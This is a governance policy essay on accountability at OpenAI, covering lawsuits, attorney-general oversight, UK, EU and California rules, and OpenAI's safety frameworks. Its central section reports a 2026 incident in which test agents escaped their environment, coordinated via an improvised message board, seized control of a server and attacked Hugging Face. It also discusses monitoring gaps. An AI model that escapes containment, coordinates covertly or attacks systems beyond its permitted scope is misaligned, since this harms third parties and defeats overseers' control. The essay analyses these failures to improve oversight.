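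However, narrow standing rules reduce the number of lawsuits without screening plaintiffs for their motives. Standing depends on a plaintiff's connection to the charity, so Musk could sue, even as a competitor, because he had donated. A safety researcher with no company to promote would have had no case without a donation.

The suit also did not paralyse OpenAI, which restructured and raised $122 billion while the case was pending. A small charity facing dozens of suits might cope much worse. The judge had other ways to limit the burden. For example, she dismissed the self-dealing claim in March 2025 because Musk and his co-plaintiff Shivon Zilis, both former directors, no longer held a position that let them sue. The public also benefited from the trial, because Brockman's notes and much of the testimony about Altman's dismissal would otherwise have remained private.

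Relator status could admit better plaintiffs without opening the courts to everyone, because the attorney general can consider both the claim and the person bringing it. Musk and Zilis asked for this status, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, hadn't responded by March 2025. Musk had meanwhile named Bonta as a defendant because Bonta hadn't answered Musk's attempts to make him a plaintiff. If a rule required the attorney general to answer such requests within 90 days and publish the reasons, outsiders would at least know whether the state objected to the claim or to the plaintiff.

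### The attorneys general as a forum

California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI avoids most of the problems that defeated Musk. Its terms are in a signed document, so the attorney general doesn't have to reconstruct them from emails or prove a donor's intentions. The state also gets advance notice of some changes, so it can object before they happen. In Bovens's terms, the attorney general is a forum that can demand explanations and seek consequences in court.

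Outsiders can't see how well this forum works. OpenAI's leaders must meet regularly with the attorneys general's offices, but Not For Private Gain found nothing public about how often they meet or what they discuss. If the state accepted a bad explanation for a risky release, the public wouldn't know that OpenAI had given one.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are also elected, which gives them a reason to act when the public is angry. But OpenAI's mission concerns all of humanity, and most people can't vote in either state. The memorandum reflects this difference by requiring OpenAI to keep its headquarters in California and, according to Not For Private Gain, requiring the nonprofit to hold its charitable assets there for the benefit of Californians. An official who wants to keep jobs and tax revenue in the state may hesitate to press a large employer over a risk that falls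 mostly on people elsewhere. The next election may also bring in someone with different priorities.

The attorneys general could reduce this weakness without publishing OpenAI's secrets. They could issue a short annual statement listing the dates and topics of their meetings, any changes they objected to and any terms they agreed to relax. Voters and journalists could then question the officials about a decision while there was still time to reverse it.

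## The Hugging Face incident: tracing responsibility inside OpenAI

In July 2026, experimental AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs since May. California's attorney general sued over the attack in November.

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the incident's immediate consequences limited, but it gave people outside OpenAI a reason to ask who had let the tests continue. Nobody had to ask that about GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI delayed it before it could do harm. OpenAI has since published a detailed account of what the agents did, but the account names almost none of the people who made the decisions.

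### The decisions before the attack

Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces a passage in which the employees say that OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

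According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same article, employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, with little involvement from Altman. Neither Brockman nor Stuckey sits on OpenAI Group's board, so the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues doesn't apply to them directly. The rule would have mattered only if someone had taken the employees' warning to the board.

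By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using an internal server as a message board. The on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". This wording does not make clear whom they advised, or whether they could have stopped the run themselves.

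On 4 July the agents overloaded the server until it failed. The next day, responders found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, and on 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server's software, about one of the flaws the agents had used. The tests "resumed" on 7 July, but OpenAI doesn't say who approved this. By 8 July agents were back on the internet.

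OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant when they dealt with the server failure. But one team had seen the board in May, and the responders had identified it on 27 June. At least two groups of staff therefore had information the leaders needed.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about OpenAI's own data. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the police. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after.

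Several bodies had some authority over these decisions on paper, including OpenAI Group's board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which has a right of approval on safety and security, and the internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

| Date | Decision | Who made it, as far as is public | Who had authority on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before | To keep testing without more monitoring | Unnamed executives | The executives and OpenAI Group's board; the SAG could recommend safeguards |
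| Late May | How to respond to the first signs | An internal team saw them; whom it told isn't public | Incident-response leaders; the SAG could advise |
| 27 June | To let the test continue | On-call staff advised it | On-call staff or their superiors; perhaps the SSC |
| 7 July | To resume testing | Not public | The executives and OpenAI Group's board; perhaps the SSC |
| 20 July | To stop the tests | OpenAI's responders and unnamed others | The executives and OpenAI Group's board; perhaps the SSC |
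| By 24 July | To investigate under SSC oversight | OpenAI | The SSC |

The SSC's role is uncertain because the contract that defines its right of approval is secret. The SAG's role is also uncertain. Its rules, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, cover models that OpenAI deploys internally, but only a few researchers used the model that mainly drove the attack, and one could reasonably argue that testing a prototype isn't deploying it. OpenAI says that the SAG and the SSC reviewed its response to the incident, but doesn't mention the company's board.

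### What the Safety and Security Committee knew

The SSC's best-defined power is to halt a release, which was of little use here because OpenAI never intended to release the model that mainly drove the attack. To stop the tests, the committee would have had to rely on its broader right of approval. The 2025 agreements also give it oversight of the company's practices in "model development and deployment", which surely includes testing, but that doesn't necessarily entitle the committee to hear about every alarm.

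Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that it didn't know whether the SSC had played any part in these events, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes. This is the most important gap in the public record. If the committee knew in June that agents were getting out and let the tests continue, its members have to explain why. If nobody told the committee, the executives have to explain why, or whoever should have written a rule requiring them to report the escapes to it.

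A warning can easily fail to reach a committee of part-time directors. Suppose it has to pass from staff to incident leaders, then to executives, then to the committee. If each group passes on 70 percent of warnings, the committee hears of only 34 percent. OpenAI could avoid this by requiring staff to report any escape from a test environment directly to the committee's chair.

There is decent evidence that the SSC can influence the company when it does know something. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, testified at the Musk trial that it had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that the company hadn't pushed back. At other times, its requests for more data had delayed a model. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee, and the public still doesn't know which models he meant or why the committee wanted to delay them. The company may not have pushed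 back because executives respect the SSC, or because the SSC asked only for delays they could easily accept. Kolter testified on 12 May, the day an agent posted the first note on the message board, so his testimony can't cover what followed.

Bret Taylor, by contrast, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety." His testimony is weak evidence about the SSC's legal powers, but better evidence of where OpenAI's leaders expect safety work to happen. Executives who share Taylor's view may not think to call the committee when a test goes wrong.

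### The advocates' compliance review

Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's conduct against the 2025 agreements point by point, and didn't find the company in clear breach of any of the 20 commitments it rated. The reviewers work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so they might be expected to judge OpenAI harshly.

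| Rating | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |

The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. For example, the coalition presumes that the SSC still has its contractual right of approval because nobody has said otherwise. It rates the SSC's power to require safeguards or halt releases as compliant, based on Kolter's testimony. That rating is fairly persuasive because it is a concession from critics.

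The three commitments that OpenAI may have broken concern the resources it gives the nonprofit, the independence of the company's directors, and their duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. The coalition's case on the last is weak. It argues that the Hugging Face attack and other incidents raise doubts about whether the company gives safety enough priority, but a bad outcome doesn't show that the directors weighed shareholders' profits, or that they considered the tests at all. The New York Times' report about release dates, published later that month, is more relevant, though it concerns executives and not the board.

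### Unclear authority, poor monitoring or haste

OpenAI has admitted that unclear authority was part of the problem. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and escalated them. It promises clearer rules on which teams must respond and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". The technical report also promises to "clarify decision rights". Although companies often promise clearer procedures after an accident, whatever caused it, these promises correspond to the two decisions whose makers are hardest to identify, those of 27 June and 7 July.

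The failure to pass on the message-board sightings is the best example of unclear authority. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later traced it to misalignment, meaning the models pursued their tasks in ways their developers didn't intend. The technical report acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. An employee who sees agents leaving each other notes may not know which team to tell, and each team may think another is responsible.

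The ambiguity about whom staff should tell doesn't look strategic. OpenAI wrote its procedures when few people expected agents to organise themselves, and nobody obviously gained from the confusion. OpenAI's silence about what the SSC knew is more likely to be deliberate, because a brief statement from the company would end it.

Poor monitoring was a separate failure. OpenAI normally uses automated monitors to read the reasoning that its models write out as they work, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Clearer lines of authority wouldn't have produced that alert. But an alert isn't enough by itself, since a different tool raised one on 27 June and the test continued even though people investigated it correctly.

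It is harder to say whether the on-call staff made a mistake that day because they lacked authority or because they misjudged the danger. OpenAI's new procedure would help in either case because it makes a pause the default, so nobody has to persuade others to allow one. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June responders had confirmed that the agents were misusing the server, so this rule would have required them to pause the activity if OpenAI had put the alert in the most severe class.

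The two employees' emails reached executives who could have changed the tests, and the executives replied as they did because they were in a hurry. Naming a responsible officer in a charter wouldn't have helped, because everybody in the exchange already knew who was in charge. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff raised concerns about security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The problem is therefore older than the structure OpenAI adopted in 2025, so that structure can't be its only cause.

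It is uncertain whether haste also explains the restart on 7 July. OpenAI resumed testing within two days of finding that someone had taken over the server, which seems fast. But its staff had closed the flaw they knew about, and a release date can't have been the reason for testing a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A release date may have been a reason for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a less important part in the attack and which OpenAI has since released.

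OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but Forlini reports that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July. They studied how the agents behaved and had no mandate to examine the decision of 27 June or the handling of the server failure. A broader mandate might have settled some of the questions about responsibility. OpenAI's own report focuses on technical lessons and leaves the company's decision-making to a separate review, which was still under way in August.

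OpenAI's plan also doesn't require anyone to tell the SSC about a misalignment incident. Its new protocol for these incidents covers only when and how staff must escalate a problem, which teams respond and who decides. The committee could therefore learn of the next escape late, as it may have with this one.

### The letter from three dismissed employees

OpenAI's internal rules were also unclear about what staff could tell outsiders, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed in the autumn. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote in October to the SSC, the SAG and a third oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council, warning of an environment in which "fear and unclear rules" hold back safety work. They argued that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI had to guess what was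 allowed.

Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented and says OpenAI was still developing its internal policies at the time. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models easy to monitor. He says he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Jasmine Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email because IT hadn't removed her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

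This is one side of an employment dispute, and OpenAI may have reasons that the letter leaves out. Dismissed employees have a motive to call the rules unclear, because breaking a clear rule would help justify their dismissal. Wang's account concerns a mistake over access and has little to do with ambiguous policy. Korbak's claim is easier to test. If OpenAI had a written policy at the time on what staff could share with METR, it could show that policy to the SSC, which could compare it with what he did.

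Even if the dismissals were justified, uncertainty about the reasons can affect the people who remain. Hadfield argued for vague laws on the grounds that a company unsure where the line is may keep a safe distance from it. For the remaining employees, keeping a safe distance would mean telling outside investigators less. The letter asks OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such organisations and to honour Altman's public commitment of 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees.

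The letter addresses all three bodies as having "oversight responsibility for safety", so each could leave the reply to the others. The SSC has the best claim to answer, because the SAG only makes recommendations to the company's management.

### California sues both defendants

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It is suing under a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, and claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares.

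OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI concealed anything serious, since many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But the public couldn't judge that without knowing about them. It would also be useful to know which number the SSC had.

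The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The 2025 memorandum already required OpenAI's leaders to meet regularly with the attorney general's office. If the accusation is right, those meetings didn't give the office the information it needed.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a challenge that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI has been "extensive and transparent" in its efforts to understand the problem and has worked constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He has a point about other labs, since Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems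 during tests (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). Not For Private Gain, however, considers OpenAI's case the most serious, partly because its agents found previously unknown flaws and worked together on a large scale. The incidents at other labs also don't explain why OpenAI's staff let the June test continue.

The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants together would owe at most $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth $852 billion. If it counted each misled customer as a violation, a million customers would cost each defendant up to $2.5 billion. The orders probably matter more for safety than the penalties, because the court could use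 them to specify who must approve a dangerous test.

Suing both OpenAI Group and the Foundation weakens any defence that relies on divided authority. If sued alone, the company could have pointed out that a Foundation committee oversaw its safety practices, and the Foundation could have answered that the company ran the tests. In the laboratory experiments on delegation, a decider escaped some blame by involving somebody else, but a judge with both parties in court can question each about the other. The judge can also issue an order that binds both, so neither could later say that the necessary change was up to the other.

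It doesn't make the Foundation liable for everything the company did. The complaint refers to the two together as "OpenAI", but the state will presumably have to show what the Foundation itself did or failed to do before collecting penalties from it. The Foundation's best defence may be that nobody told the SSC about the escapes, but using it would also mean admitting that the committee couldn't oversee the tests.

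The two defendants probably won't expose each other's failures, as defendants with opposed interests might, because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and would be accusing themselves. The evidence about the SSC will more likely have to come from documents the state obtains. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device in California that lets a plaintiff add people or companies once it learns who they are. The state could use it if the documents show who approved the restart.

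The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and it may never reach a verdict. OpenAI also faces a subpoena from Alabama, and other states have asked it to preserve documents. If California settles, OpenAI could pay a penalty and tighten its procedures without disclosing what the SSC knew before the attack. The attorney general could prevent this by making that disclosure a condition of the settlement.

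## Rules that require responsibility to be assigned by name

California will have to use documents and witnesses to work out who let OpenAI's tests restart on 7 July. If OpenAI were a British bank, its regulators would probably already have a statement identifying the executive in charge of the systems that failed. Newer rules in the European Union and California also call for AI developers to describe how they organise responsibility for risk, but don't require them to name anyone.

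### Britain's senior managers

After a series of scandals, including the rigging of the LIBOR interest rate, Britain's Parliament appointed the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which published its conclusions in *Changing banking for good* (2013). According to New Statesman's *Five questions answered* (2013), the commission found that executives knew nobody would punish them for what they couldn't see, so they "promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who couldn't plead ignorance claimed that everyone had been party to the decision. Dana and colleagues had observed similar wilful ignorance in the laboratory, and the claim that everyone shared in the decision is an example of Thompson's problem of many hands.

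Regulators already had to approve people for senior posts in banks. But Andrew Tyrie, chairman of the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, called personal accountability "little more than an illusion" in many parts of banking, according to Pioneers Post's *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (2013). The commission wanted banks to assign their most important responsibilities to particular people, on the condition that they "are aware of those responsibilities and have formally accepted them", as quoted in the Bank of England's *Response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*. The government agreed with the main recommendations within three weeks, according to Jennings-Mares's *Changing Banking for Good or for Better?* (2013). The Senior Managers regime began in March 2016.

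Each senior manager at a bank now has a statement of responsibilities listing what that person answers for. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map showing how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. If a payment system fails, the regulator can look up who was responsible for it and ask whether that person took reasonable steps to prevent the failure. The manager can't answer that the whole board decided, because the bank assigned the responsibility before anyone knew what would go wrong.

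The commission also wanted to make some managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) objected that this was unfair because boards usually take key decisions collectively. Parliament adopted the reversed burden of proof but later abandoned it, so the regulator has to prove that a manager fell short.

Regulators have punished few people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many couldn't use their accounts. Abarca had accepted a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them well enough. His case is closer to a dangerous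 model release than Staley's is, because it concerned how much evidence a named executive needed before a risky launch.

It is hard to tell how well the regime works. In the authority's own evaluation, published in 2020, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed thought it had improved behaviour. But firms may give their regulator favourable answers, and there was no comparable group of British banks without the regime. The small number of fines could mean that managers became more careful or that cases are difficult to prove. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes aimed at halving the regime's burden on firms while keeping individual responsibility for senior managers, which suggests that they objected mainly to the paperwork.

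A bank needs its regulator's approval before it appoints most senior managers. Neither the EU nor California approves the people who run AI labs, so a lab could assign responsibility for a serious risk to someone without the experience or standing to manage it.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act gives extra duties to companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they meet these duties by following a Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign the code must "clearly define, assign and document" responsibilities for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. These responsibilities include overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance (checking that the arrangements function). They must also base decisions about developing,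 releasing and using a model on whether they judge its risks acceptable.

A lab that carefully applied such a rule to its tests would have had to decide who was responsible for the risk of an escape and who oversaw that person. Staff who saw agents leaving each other notes would then have known whom to tell.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the Code is voluntary, although the duties behind it have applied since 2 August 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects companies that sign to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and scheduled the European Commission's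 power to impose them to begin in August 2026.

Outsiders may never see how a company has assigned its responsibilities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies must keep detailed records for at least ten years but publish only high-level summaries, and only when this is needed to reduce risks. The regulator can therefore have much more information than the public for holding a company to account.

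### What California asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

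This wording doesn't require the developer to say who decides anything. A framework could probably satisfy it by describing annual compliance reviews, without mentioning who can stop a release.

The state attorney general enforces the law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to CIO Dive. A company with $20 billion in annual sales could be fined $600 million under the EU AI Act.

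Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack isn't known to have caused any of these. The attack might still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's November lawsuit relies instead on laws that don't require anyone to have been hurt.

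SB 53 could become a national model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework based on state laws, including SB 53. If Congress copied SB 53's clause on internal governance, federal law wouldn't require developers to name their decision-makers either.

### How a penalty can make promises vaguer

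SB 53 punishes a developer for breaking its own framework but lets the developer choose many of the promises in it. Suppose a lab plans ten major releases and considers promising outside tests of each. If it expects to miss two of the tests, the promise could cost it $2 million in fines. If it writes that it "may" arrange outside tests, it can miss all ten and owe nothing. The fines are small for a large lab, but a finding that it broke a safety law could also hurt it in other lawsuits. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to remove every promise the law doesn't require, even if its engineers intend to fulfill them all.

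Britain's regime limits this problem because regulators specify responsibilities that a bank must assign, and leaving one unassigned is itself a breach. SB 53's protections are weaker and do little about a promise that the developer never made. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

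### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has published two documents on the same risks, one voluntary and one to comply with regulation. The voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out five months before the governor signed SB 53. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU Code. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the voluntary one.

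| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates; the board may reverse the decision | Makes two OpenAI companies responsible for compliance and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details |
| The most dangerous capabilities | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Don't deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
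| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with outsiders if it thinks a release warrants this and testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and some models still in development | Covers them in some cases |
| Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |

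The critics are right that the newer document commits OpenAI to less in several places. Its highest tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as the voluntary framework's "Critical" threshold, but the document doesn't require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches that tier. "May solicit" is a weaker example, because the older promise of outside testing also depends on OpenAI deciding that a release warrants it.

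The newer document is broader in other respects. It sets a much lower threshold for severe harm and covers attempts to manipulate people, such as election interference, which the voluntary framework leaves to other policies.

Its section on allocating responsibility is the most disappointing. It makes one company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, for complying with the EU Code. OpenAI Ireland's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. A regulator can learn from this which company to fine, but not who approves a release. The reader has to look that up in the voluntary framework, and it isn't clear whether referring to the framework makes its procedures legally binding. "Update and approval process" lists seven people or groups who may propose changes and puts the legal department in charge of the process, but doesn't identify anyone who approves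 the changes.

OpenAI had an example to follow. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a free template for companies following the EU Code, has a section on defining and allocating responsibilities.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) gave a reason for keeping two documents. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the newer document as an application of relevant parts to specific legal obligations. This division is sensible because a company may want to revise its scientific methods faster than its legal definitions. But it also keeps some of the strongest promises out of the document that SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow. Not For Private Gain argues that this casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to those promises. This slightly overstates the problem, because a company can intend to keep a promise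 without wanting to be fined for breaking it.

The voluntary promises weren't firm either. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber capabilities. At that threshold, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had paused some of Astra's training and testing, but it restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It had added safeguards, including monitoring. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to OpenAI's use of computing power. But OpenAI hadn't yet put a Critical standard into the framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its newer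 training practices.

It is therefore debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise. The framework defines fairly precisely what triggers a halt, but it doesn't specify which safeguards would be good enough to continue. The chief executive or a designee makes that decision on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. When the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made the related complaint that the framework set no level of assurance for safeguards and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI wrote the framework before SB 53 existed, so fear of liability can't explain its gaps, although that fear may explain why the company left the halt out of the later document.

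### A safety committee that the law requires

Fan and Nguyen want to amend corporate law so that every AI start-up must have a safety committee on its board. They see this as a remedy for the problems that led labs to adopt unusual structures. The committee would help most at a lab without a mission guardian, where there may be no director with a specific duty to ask about safety. Investors and founders also couldn't bargain the committee away, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause.

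Having a committee doesn't guarantee much by itself. OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee throughout the Hugging Face incident, and nobody outside the company knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier escapes. A majority shareholder could elect directors who never object and put them on the committee. A law would therefore also need to give the committee the right to receive incident reports automatically, its own staff, and the power to halt tests as well as releases. The law could copy SB 53's revenue threshold to exempt very small companies. Since American corporate law is mostly state law, a lab might avoid the requirement by incorporating in another state.

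With those additions, the proposal is worth adopting as a minimum. Each committee member could still shift responsibility to the others, so the law should make the chair personally responsible for ensuring that the committee examines each serious incident.

### Scapegoats and overcautious officers

Naming one person can be unfair. The intermediaries in Oexl and Grossman's experiment took blame for outcomes they couldn't prevent, and a lab could name a safety officer to take blame in the same way. Britain's regime reduces this risk by including the chief executive among the named managers and requiring them all to accept their responsibilities formally. An officer with no power to stop a release should refuse to accept responsibility for it. If the chief executive overrules an officer who has that power, a written record of the decision would move the responsibility to the chief executive.

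Named officers may also become too cautious. Suppose a release is worth 100 to society and has a 5 percent chance of doing 1,000 in harm. Its expected value is 100 − 50 = 50, so it should go ahead. The officer gains 0.5 from approving it but loses 20 if the harm occurs. That is an expected loss of 1, which exceeds the gain, so the officer blocks the release. If officers who took reasonable steps escape punishment 80 percent of the time, an officer who took them has an expected loss of 0.2 and approves the release.

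This is a good argument for protecting people whose careful decisions turned out badly, but a weaker one against naming anyone. The executives who received warnings before the Hugging Face attack were in a hurry to release models, and a little more caution would have been useful. When the possible harm is catastrophic, an unnecessary delay usually does less damage than releasing too early.

### What a usable assignment has to state

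Existing rules and frameworks contain most of the elements needed to assign authority clearly, but no single one contains them all.

| What it must state | Where a version exists | What that version leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | OpenAI's voluntary framework: the chief executive or a designee | Who the designee is, and whether that person has accepted the job, as the Bank of England would require |
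| On what trigger | The same framework: a Critical capability halts development | Which safeguards would be good enough for development to resume |
| Who must be told | The California Legislature's deadlines for reporting incidents to the state | Whom staff must tell inside the company, and how soon |
| Who can override the decision | OpenAI's voluntary framework: the board may reverse it | Which board, since OpenAI now has two |
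| What the company publishes | SB 53: the framework, and the reasons for any material change | Who approved a particular release |

OpenAI has started to address the reporting gap. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

A complete rule for a decision like the restart of 7 July could be short. If a serious alert stops a test, only the head of safety systems may restart it, after confirming in writing that staff have fixed the cause. The head of safety systems must send that confirmation to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee 24 hours before the restart, which the committee can forbid. Within 30 days, the company must publish the date of the alert, the office that approved the restart and any objection from the committee.
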